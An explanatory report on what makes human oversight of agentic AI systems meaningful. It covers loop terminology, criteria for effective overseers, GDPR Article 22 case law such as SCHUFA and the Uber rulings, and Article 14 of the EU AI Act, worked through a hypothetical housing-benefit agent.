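# Meaningful human oversight of AI systems that choose their own next step

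## Human oversight and systems that choose their own steps

Human oversight of an AI system is the set of arrangements through which people watch the system in use and can correct or stop it. Examples include a bank clerk who may overrule a credit score and an engineer who can take a faulty chatbot offline. The overseer is the natural person an organisation assigns to this task. Two well-known provisions of European Union law rely on overseers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions in which no human took a real part. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to come with the means for people to oversee them.

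Such rules are usually based on the idea of a machine that takes in a case and returns a result, which a person then accepts or rejects. An AI agent fits this description poorly because it pursues a goal through a series of steps that it chooses and carries out itself, usually with software tools. It might search a database, send a message, or make a payment, and after each step it decides what to do next. It is hard to say what a person would need to oversee such a system in a way that makes a difference, and whether anyone can have it.

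### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the overseer's place relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an output and acts on it.

A human *in the loop* is a necessary part of the cycle. When a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, for example, the refusal goes out only after a loan officer confirms it. A human *on the loop* watches the cycle and can step in. Driverless metro trains leave the platform on their own, while a controller follows them on a screen and can halt one. In practice, if the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop keeps running.

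In the third, newer position, a human *over the loop* sets the goals and limits within which the system acts, but does not approve its actions one by one or watch them as they happen. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group lead whose agent manages her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and turning down unimportant requests. She decides in advance which commitments it must respect and which items it must bring to her. Afterwards she goes through the logs and revises her instructions.

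Writers do not yet agree on the terms. Singh and Szajnfarber's taxonomy includes "human over the loop" as a category, while Baum and Laux, in earlier work, treated much the same position as a variant of being on the loop. Timing is the more useful distinction. Oversight from in or on the loop is normally *reactive*, responding to what the system has done or is about to do. Oversight from over the loop is *anticipatory*, because the person sets goals, limits and hand-over conditions before the system acts and revises them later. One person can do both. The group lead is over the loop for her correspondence as a whole and in the loop for the few messages that her rules send back to her.

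Baum and colleagues trace human oversight of AI to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes how an operator's job changes once a machine does the operating. Sheridan gives the supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring its work, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. Of these, people are worst at monitoring over long periods, because their attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. This was already true in industrial plants and aircraft, where the supervisor could at least check a reading against a physical fact.

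### Where "meaningful" comes from

A position in the loop guarantees very little. A loan officer who confirms every refusal unread is still in the loop.

This problem came up early in the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36, named after a rule on the legal review of new weapons, began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the case of a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him to. He literally controls the weapon, but the campaigners thought that this was not nearly enough. Diplomats took the phrase into the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and philosophers later developed a theory of meaningful human control in which control depends on whether a system's behaviour follows the reasons of the people responsible for it.

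The EU's national data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, also used the word "meaningful", but for a different reason. They worried that companies would put a person at the end of an automated process purely to escape Article 22, so they wrote in guidelines of 2017, revised in early 2018, that human oversight of a decision has to be meaningful and not a token gesture.

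In both debates, "meaningful" describes human involvement that can change the outcome and is not just a formality. Article 14 of the AI Act uses a different term, "effectively overseen". The two terms overlap, but oversight that is not a sham can still be ineffective. An overseer who acts in good faith and has full power to change the result can fail because she does not notice what is going wrong.

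The older word is still in use. On 16 November 2026, two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The advisers argue that the traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They would let lower-risk applications move faster, and they want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". The abstract uses the phrase "human oversight" here, without "meaningful". The phrase "meaningful human oversight" appears in a commentary, DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Its publisher, an American non-profit, read the abstract and the Commission's news page and quotes the phrase as the advisers'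 own.

The advisers name high autonomy and difficulty of reversal alongside high risk, as separate grounds for stronger oversight. On that reading, an agent could warrant stronger oversight because it acts alone or because its actions are hard to reverse, even if no statute lists its use as high-risk.

The European Parliament has used similar language about the EU's own offices. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, members voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for AI in EU institutions to stay "human-centred" and subject to human oversight, and not to lead to purely automated political decisions. Neither the resolution nor the advisers' statement is binding, but both are evidence that European policymakers expect a great deal from oversight.

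DG Humana make the fair complaint that such texts can promise to protect human agency without specifying whose. It might be the agency of the operator, the overseer, or the person the system makes a decision about. For example, an overseer can have plenty of discretion while an applicant has no way to reach her.

### Four conditions

Testing whether human oversight is meaningful requires specific criteria. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) propose the most usable ones in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. They start from the claim that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions.

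- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does, or what follows from it. She can reject an output, correct it, switch the system off or repair the consequences.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, how far she can trust it here, whom it affects and what her own options are.
- **Self-control.** She is able to reach her own judgement and act on it. Exhaustion or distraction can take this away from someone who has all the authority and information she could want.
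- **Fitting intentions.** She is actually trying to reduce the risks. An overseer who wants only to clear her queue before five o'clock does not meet this condition, and neither does one who wants the system to fail.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions on the list are roughly what philosophers require before they hold a person morally responsible for something. On this view, an effective overseer is morally responsible for the outcome and also means well. If this is right, an organisation that denies its overseer the power or knowledge to do her job also weakens its grounds for blaming her afterwards.

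DG Humana offers a hypothetical case to test the list of conditions. A clerk in a housing office oversees a tool that ranks applicants. Each morning she receives two hundred names in order, with a one-line reason beside each, and she may move any name up or down. She has forty minutes, or twelve seconds a name. On paper, her causal power is complete. Her epistemic access is poor, since she cannot see what the ranking left out or how the tool produced the reasons. Few people could exercise independent judgement at that rate for long. Nothing suggests that her intentions are bad. She therefore meets two conditions at most, but the office will still report that a human checks every case.

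The four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues have limits. They rest on argument and a synthesis of earlier research, not on an experiment that compared good overseers with bad ones. They also set no thresholds. An overseer needs *sufficient* power and *suitable* access, but somebody still has to decide how much that is for a housing office or a hospital. The conditions also describe a single person, while in a large organisation the employee who understands the system may well not be the one who is allowed to stop it. They still work well as a checklist for finding out what is missing, and they do not assume any particular kind of machine.

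### One output per case, or a run of steps

The clerk's ranking tool belongs to the older kind. A scoring tool receives the data on a case, performs one calculation, returns one output, such as a rank, a risk score or a recommendation, and then stops. What happens next is determined by a person, or by a fixed rule that a person wrote. The obvious point for oversight is between the output and its use.

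An agent runs in a cycle. In the common design, a language model receives a goal, a description of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. It then chooses a step, such as searching a particular register for a particular name. Ordinary software around the model carries out the search and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing again. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or reaches a limit that somebody has set. The whole series of steps on one task is called a run.

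The overseer cannot have a list of the agent's steps beforehand, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and two runs on the same task may take different routes. The steps also affect the world directly, and some, such as sending a letter, cannot be undone if the agent later reaches a different conclusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the legal difficulty: regulators have tended to assume that an AI system affects the world through its human users, and this assumption does not hold for agents.

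Gardhouse and colleagues use a vending machine as their main illustration. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it was to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees asked for, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and ended the month with a loss. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models and oversight tools, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These models are now old and the sums are trivial, but the form of the failure is still relevant. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, no single output accounted for it. A reviewer who looked at any one discount might have let it pass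 as a reasonable gesture to a customer.

Baum and colleagues argue that reactive oversight faces a dilemma. If a person approves every step, the run becomes a series of small human decisions, and the organisation loses its reason for using an agent. If the person reviews only overall patterns, they learn of harm after it has happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that reactive oversight needs an anticipatory part alongside it. Their argument is structural and contains no measurements. The objection to approving every step is weaker when only a few steps can do serious damage, because an office could require approval for those steps alone. How well this works depends on whether the reviewer can judge a dangerous step without knowing the steps that led to it.

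### A housing-benefit agent

In an invented example, a municipality uses an agent to review the files of people who receive housing benefit. For each file, the agent reads the documents, queries the population and income registers, writes to the applicant if something is missing, and drafts a decision. It can also suspend payments. It handles 400 files a day at about 25 steps a file, or about 10,000 steps a day. A caseworker oversees it. If she spent a full eight-hour day on this alone, she would have 72 seconds for each file, or just under three seconds for each step.

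Suppose that at step 4 in one file, the agent checks the income register, which still lists a job the applicant left in the spring, and infers that she has undeclared wages. At step 9 it writes to ask for payslips, using the address in the population register, but she has recently moved. The run pauses until the deadline and resumes with no answer from her. At step 21 the agent drafts a decision that she failed to cooperate, and at step 22 it suspends her rent support.

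No single step here is absurd. The agent consulted the right registers, asked before it acted and waited as long as the rules require. If the municipality had used a scoring tool, the caseworker would have received a flag on the file and might have picked up the phone before anything else happened. Now suppose the agent needs her approval only for suspensions. She receives a request at step 22, along with an unanswered letter and a missed deadline, both of them real, but the outdated job came up eighteen steps earlier.

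## When a human's part in a decision counts under data protection law

If the caseworker approves the suspension at step 22, the municipality will want to say that a person took the decision. Article 22 GDPR does not apply if the caseworker took a real part in it. If the agent decided alone, the municipality needs one of three special justifications, and the applicant gains extra rights against it.

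Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's overview, links the rule to human dignity, the principle that nobody should be a mere object at a machine's disposal. The duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. In the housing-benefit example, this is the municipality.

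### What the article covers

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union identified three conditions that must all be met for the rule to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice reads the word broadly, partly because a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, states that a decision "may include a measure". A decision need not be a formal ruling by an official.

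The housing-benefit case easily meets the effects condition. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of data protection authorities, explained in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that a decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, legal status or position under a contract. Its examples include decisions to grant or deny housing benefit. An effect is "similarly significant" if it is about as serious as a legal effect, for example when a bank's software refuses credit or an employer's software rejects a job applicant.

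Although the text grants a right, both the Working Party and the Court of Justice treat it as a prohibition, which binds controllers even if nobody invokes it. This matters because an applicant who does not know that an agent handled her file can hardly object.

Despite the prohibition, a controller may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. According to the Working Party, a controller cannot rely on the contract exception if it could reach the same goal by an effective but less intrusive method. A municipality has no contract with benefit claimants, and consent means little when someone's rent depends on giving it, so in practice the municipality needs a law that authorises full automation. That law must contain safeguards for the people affected. Further conditions apply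 if the decision uses sensitive data, such as the health records that a benefit file may well contain.

One of the safeguards is the right to obtain human intervention, which is easy to confuse with human involvement in the original decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect. The person affected can request intervention afterwards because the decision was automated. The Working Party expects the reviewer to examine all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new the person supplies, and to have the authority and capability to change the result. The person may also state their point of view and contest the decision.

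Information rights also depend on whether a decision is solely or partly automated. A controller that takes solely automated decisions must give people meaningful information about the logic involved. Scholars dispute whether this duty extends to partly automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) notes in a commentary on the Dutch case law. A controller can therefore reduce its duties to the people it decides about by adding a human reviewer. If the reviewer contributes nothing, those people lose these rights without benefiting from human review.

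### The test for human involvement

The Working Party warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For example, if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, those decisions are still solely automated.

Under the Working Party's test for oversight that is more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In one of the Working Party's examples, a decision is not solely automated when software produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding.

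These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues proposed. Authority is a kind of causal power, and competence and data belong to epistemic access. The Working Party did not mention time or fatigue, so its requirements cover them only indirectly. A clerk who has twelve seconds for each name, for example, cannot consider all the relevant data, however competent she is.

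The meaning of "all the relevant data" is also unclear when software has gathered the data. It could mean everything in the file, or everything a careful caseworker would have wanted in the file. With a credit application, the two are often similar because the form determines what the bank collects. An agent chooses what to look up, so its file may lack much of what the caseworker would have wanted.

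The guidelines do not bind courts, although the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party in 2018, endorsed them. They advise controllers to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when assessing the risks of their processing. This advice suits agents particularly well, because the municipality would have to write down that a human is involved only at step 22 of a 25-step run, whereas the record for a scoring tool might take one line.

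### What Uber could show about its reviewers

The most instructive cases on human involvement concern Uber drivers. Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber argued that its software only issued alerts and that a specialised team investigated each one, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this process as meaningful human intervention, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

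However, the court had not tested Uber's explanation. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that under Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether Uber's procedure was any good.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result for three of the four drivers, holding that the decisions about them were solely automated. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before deactivating the account. Nobody disputed this, and the judges considered it plausible that a human had really intervened.

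WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the same case adds that the team worked in Kraków and that the judges wanted to know how often it had spoken to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, and then decided based on the conversation. Uber gave them no such examples or figures. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports a stronger finding, that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The more detailed accounts support the narrower conclusion that Uber failed to show the reviews were more than symbolic.

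The narrower finding is still useful because it means that a controller relying on its reviewers must be able to show what they did, and an organisation chart or a protocol is not enough. It is less clear how much the interview should count. An interview is valuable because it can bring in facts the software never had, but a reviewer can also conduct a polite interview with her mind already made up. The published accounts do not suggest that the judges looked into this.

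On the same day, the court ruled on requests for information by drivers for Ola, a competitor of Uber. According to the Ola entry in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earning profile and the allocation of rides. The court classed the fraud score and the allocation of rides as automated decisions. Eight months later, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be a decision.

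A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's systems had blocked drivers without human intervention, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, and that Uber has appealed.

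This case is legally easier than the one about the team in Kraków because there was no reviewer whose work anyone had to assess. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first, though the Working Party's test requires more than a look. More importantly for the housing-benefit agent, the fine covers *temporary* deactivations. If it is upheld on appeal, a controller will find it hard to argue that a suspension is too provisional to count as a decision.

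### When a score is already the decision

In the Uber cases, everyone agreed on what the decision was but disputed whether a person or the software had made it. SCHUFA raised the harder question of which step in a process counts as the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether consumers will repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself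 be a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice said that calculating a credit score could itself be a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. On those facts, the score played a "determining role", and calculating it was already a decision with significant effects.

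The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to give her one but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's calculation as the decision, and found the "solely automated" condition met because that calculation was automatic. When the calculation is the decision, a person who acts on the result afterwards is not part of it. What the bank's employees did therefore mattered only as evidence of how heavily the bank relied on the result.

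Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, observed a week after the judgment that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the Court of Justice had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling therefore extends only to cases that fit that description. Agreement with the score in "almost all cases" was enough, but it is unclear whether 70% would be. The rate of agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a bank employee who investigated every application from scratch would still agree with a very accurate score most of the time.

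### Decisions made in stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had already argued in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that five problems make Article 22 hard to apply to processes that combine several automated and manual stages.

When a process has several stages, it may be unclear which stage contains the decision. An early automated stage can also rule out some outcomes before a human is involved. Suppose that software removes half of the applicants for a flat and a housing officer then chooses carefully among the rest. Her choice is meaningful, but she never considers the applicants the software removed.

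A process can also have adequate human involvement on average and still be fully automated for some people. If an official examines most applications but software rejects those with an incomplete form, a statistic about overall human involvement will not show that some applicants had no human review. Binns and Veale also ask whether "significant" refers to the effects a stage could have or only to those it actually has. A fraud check that clears an applicant does her no harm, although it could have led to her being refused the benefit. They also warn that focusing on the final step distracts people from earlier ones, which may matter more.

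They doubted that courts and regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. SCHUFA settles where the decision is made for one arrangement, in which one company calculates a score and another nearly always follows it, but it does not provide a general method. The doubt still seems justified for processes whose stages vary from case to case, including an agent's run, because the agent itself determines the stages.

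### Changes in Dutch guidance, British law and the EU text

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on what meaningful human intervention requires. According to PPC Land, the draft demanded that human assessors have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and that they use it when there is reason to. The requirement to use that authority goes beyond the wording of the Working Party's test, which concerns what a reviewer is able to do and what she considers. An assessor who could overrule the system but never does, even when it is plainly wrong, would fail the Dutch version. The consultation draft is evidence of how the regulator thinks, but it does not bind courts.

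The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 in the British version. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which puts the Working Party's idea into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the product of profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers may specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

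The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said in AI guidance predating the Act that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all available input data and take additional factors into account. This is close to the Working Party's test, but "weigh and interpret" describes the mental work more precisely than "consider".

The British Act defines human involvement more explicitly but requires it less often. It allows controllers to take most significant decisions solely by automated means if they inform the person affected and let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, so a British council could not simply rely on the looser rules for housing benefit if its agent also read medical evidence in the files.

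In the EU, Article 22 remains in force unchanged. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. PPC Land still described the new text as a proposal in August 2026. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may take them. It would also make clear that a controller may rely on automation alone even if a human could have taken the decision.

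This last change concerns the contract exception. At present, someone can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract when an employee could do the job, and the Working Party's strict reading supports that argument. The new wording would remove it. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under the new wording, which is probably true. But Uber would still have had to show that its automatic deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers, and to provide the drivers with safeguards. The proposal would change little for a municipality that pays benefits under public law, because such a municipality does not use the contract exception.

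### Which of the agent's steps is the decision

None of these rulings and rules was made with AI agents in mind, so the housing-benefit case has to be argued by analogy, and several analogies are possible.

The suspension at step 22 is the obvious case because it stops the applicant's rent support, and the Working Party names the denial of housing benefit as a legal effect. If the agent suspends payments without asking anyone, the decision is solely automated and unlawful unless a statute authorises it. Since the Uber fine, it is a weak defence to argue that the payments might resume later.

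The inference at step 4, from an outdated register entry to undeclared wages, is a more interesting candidate. It has no immediate effect on the applicant, but if it nearly always leads to a suspension, it plays much the same role as OQ's credit score. The municipality could check this in the agent's logs by counting how many files with such an inference end in suspension.

Two differences weaken the comparison. First, the Court of Justice was dealing with a consumer, an agency and a bank, and it feared that neither the agency nor the bank would give the consumer an explanation. The municipality runs the whole process and has, or can obtain, all the information, so this problem does not arise. Second, SCHUFA's score was a standardised product, whereas an agent may weigh an outdated job heavily in one run and ignore it in another. This makes it harder to establish that anyone "draws strongly"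 on such inferences.

The letter at step 9 has a weaker claim to fall under Article 22, because a request for payslips is a nuisance and not a denial of benefit. But it starts the deadline that the applicant later misses, and without it the agent could not have drafted a decision that she failed to cooperate. Small automated acts that matter because of their combined effect are already being litigated. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective action, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set the pay for each ride and allocate rides to drivers. Each ride is worth little, but together they make up a driver's income. These are claims and not findings, but a ruling on them would bear directly on agents.

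One could also treat the whole run as the decision, which would remove the need to find the decisive step. The Working Party offers some support for this, since it explains "solely" as the absence of human involvement in the decision *process*. But a human contribution anywhere in the run would then seem to exempt all of it. A manager who selects the files each morning has influenced the process, but she has not considered whether any particular person should lose their benefit.

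The reading that best fits the text treats the suspension as the decision and the earlier steps as evidence of whether the caseworker had a real part in it. SCHUFA would then apply only where the figures show that an early inference settles the matter. The choice of reading can affect whether the law permits the automation. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether German law covered the calculation of scores, because the statute regulated only their *use*. Similarly, a law that allows a municipality to automate suspensions might not cover an automated finding of undeclared income if a court decided that this finding was the decision.

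Suppose the agent proposes a suspension in 8 of the day's 400 files and confirms the benefit in the other 392. The Working Party counts entitlement to a benefit as a legal effect too, so on its reading these confirmations are also decisions, made without human involvement. If the agent confirms a benefit at too low a rate, the applicant has received an automated decision that no approval request would reveal. The municipality therefore needs a legal basis for the 392 files as well, however carefully its caseworker handles the other eight.

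### Whether a signature at the end cures earlier steps

Suppose the agent must now get the caseworker's approval before it suspends anyone. With eight proposals in an eight-hour day, she has an hour for each. Lack of time, which made oversight of all 400 files impossible, is no longer the problem.

There is a respectable case that her signature is enough. Article 22 concerns decisions, and no decision affects the applicant until she signs. In the Working Party's example of a decision that is *not* solely automated, a person reviews a recommendation in light of other factors. Officials have also long signed files that others prepared. When a head of department approves a junior colleague's letter, people still regard the decision as the head's, even though the junior chose which documents to request. If automation at an early stage always made the decision solely automated, a careful review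 at the end would make no legal difference, and controllers would have less reason to employ a reviewer.

Critics can reply that the junior colleague is a poor comparison, because a department head can ask him why he trusted the register and he can remember that it looked out of date. They can also point out that by step 22 the deadline has passed without an answer. If the rules prescribe suspension for people who do not cooperate, the caseworker may have the authority to refuse but see no ground for refusing. The agent also assembled the file she is reading, so she can consider every document in it and never learn that the applicant moved house. And if a signature were always enough, any controller could escape Article 22 by adding one, which the Working Party and the Court of Justice wanted to prevent.

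Both sides are right, but about different caseworkers. One might read the agent's draft, check that the letter went out and that the deadline passed, and approve the draft. What she verified is true, but it shows only that the agent followed the procedure, and she has not considered whether the applicant had undeclared wages. Her colleague might open the income register, notice that nobody has updated the entry since spring, and call the former employer. She might then find the new address, resend the letter and extend the deadline, while the payments continue.

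The colleague's part in the decision is meaningful by any of the tests, even if she eventually approves the suspension. The earlier steps are preparation in her case because she can reopen them. This suggests that a signature makes up for an earlier automated step only if the signer can detect that the step went wrong and have it redone before the decision takes effect. This criterion is an inference from the Working Party's test and the Uber ruling, and no court has adopted it. It requires more than a power to refuse at the end, but no one has to approve all 25 steps.

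After the Uber appeal, the municipality would also need evidence that its caseworkers behave like the colleague. Useful records would include which registers they opened, how many applicants they contacted and how often they sent a file back. Experiments on over-reliance give reason to check whether a caseworker who has never refused a proposal has a very good agent or has stopped reviewing its proposals.

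If the human approval does not count, the applicant is better off in some respects, because the suspension then needs a statutory basis. The statute must give her at least the right to human intervention, to state her view and to challenge the decision. These rights could get the error corrected quickly, since she knows when her job ended and can prove it. If the approval does count, she can still rely on other parts of the GDPR. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, whoever takes the decision, and she can have both the register entry and the conclusions the agent drew from it corrected.

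She can use any of these remedies only if she knows that something has happened. PPC Land describes a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, in which nearly two in five residents were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in after an automated decision. In the example, the notice that explains the applicant's rights will go to her old address unless someone has realized that she moved.

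## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The GDPR protects people against certain decisions, while the AI Act regulates the systems behind those decisions. Many of the Act's duties start before a system is used, and they are divided between providers and deployers. The *provider* is whoever builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the housing-benefit example, if a software company supplies the agent, the company is the provider and the municipality is the deployer.

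The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law. The housing-benefit agent is an Annex III system because the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them.

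These duties do not apply yet because the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Until those dates, no authority can enforce Article 14, so anyone who wants to know what it requires of an agent has to work from the wording.

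### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their human-machine interface, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A supervising AI agent may therefore help a human overseer but cannot replace her. This limit matters because developers increasingly use one AI system to supervise another. In the second round of Anthropic's vending-machine trial, for example, a second agent acted as "CEO". The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, showed no amendments as of 27 July 2026.

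Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, so a company cannot supply an agent that often misreads the income register and leave the caseworker to find the mistakes.

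Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This is the only place where Article 14 mentions autonomy. An agent that can suspend payments needs stronger measures than one that only drafts letters, but the paragraph does not specify which measures. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. For example, the provider might build in software that blocks any suspension until a caseworker approves it, or identify an office rule that someone must telephone the applicant before any suspension.

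Recital 73, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, adds that the measures should, where appropriate, include operational constraints that the system cannot override. Withholding the access rights the language model would need to suspend someone is a stronger constraint than a written instruction not to suspend anyone, because the model might fail to follow the instruction. Recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but do not create duties.

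Paragraph 4 contains the most detailed requirements. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
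- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list fits fairly well with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues proposed. Points (d) and (e) provide causal power, and points (a) and (c) provide epistemic access. Point (b) addresses one threat to independent judgement, but people who are aware of a bias can still be influenced by it. The list does not mention fatigue or lack of time, nor does it cover the overseer's intentions, which a provider could hardly guarantee.

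The drafters seem to have had scoring tools in mind. Point (b) specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for people to use in decisions, and points (c) and (d) refer to an "output" that the overseer interprets and may reject. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the paragraph assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. Whether people can do this with agents is a technical question that the article requires the provider to resolve.

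Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by their faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. The second check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This rule, which does not cover the housing-benefit agent, shows how the legislature words a requirement for people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it.

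### Being able to oversee and actually overseeing

A provider can comply with Article 14(4) by supplying a system that a suitable person could oversee, even if no one actually does. For example, the housing-office clerk with forty minutes to check two hundred names may have a ranking tool that lets her override any rank and a manual that warns her about automation bias. The provider could then claim to meet all five points of Article 14(4), although she has no chance of checking the list in that time.

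The word "effectively" in the first paragraph limits this argument. If the provider markets its agent as a way for one caseworker to handle 400 files a day, it knows that she will have about 72 seconds for each file. An interface that takes five minutes to show how the agent reached a draft does not enable her to oversee it in that time. The provider could reply that staffing is the deployer's business. That is reasonable if the provider has said how much time oversight takes, but much less reasonable if it has marketed the agent as though oversight takes no time.

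Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective oversight with documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, which standards bodies can cover with thresholds or checklists. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button works, but to find out whether caseworkers notice wrongful suspensions, someone would have to place known errors among ordinary files and count how many the caseworkers catch. The result would depend on the staff and their workload as much as on the software, so a provider could pass in one office and fail in another.

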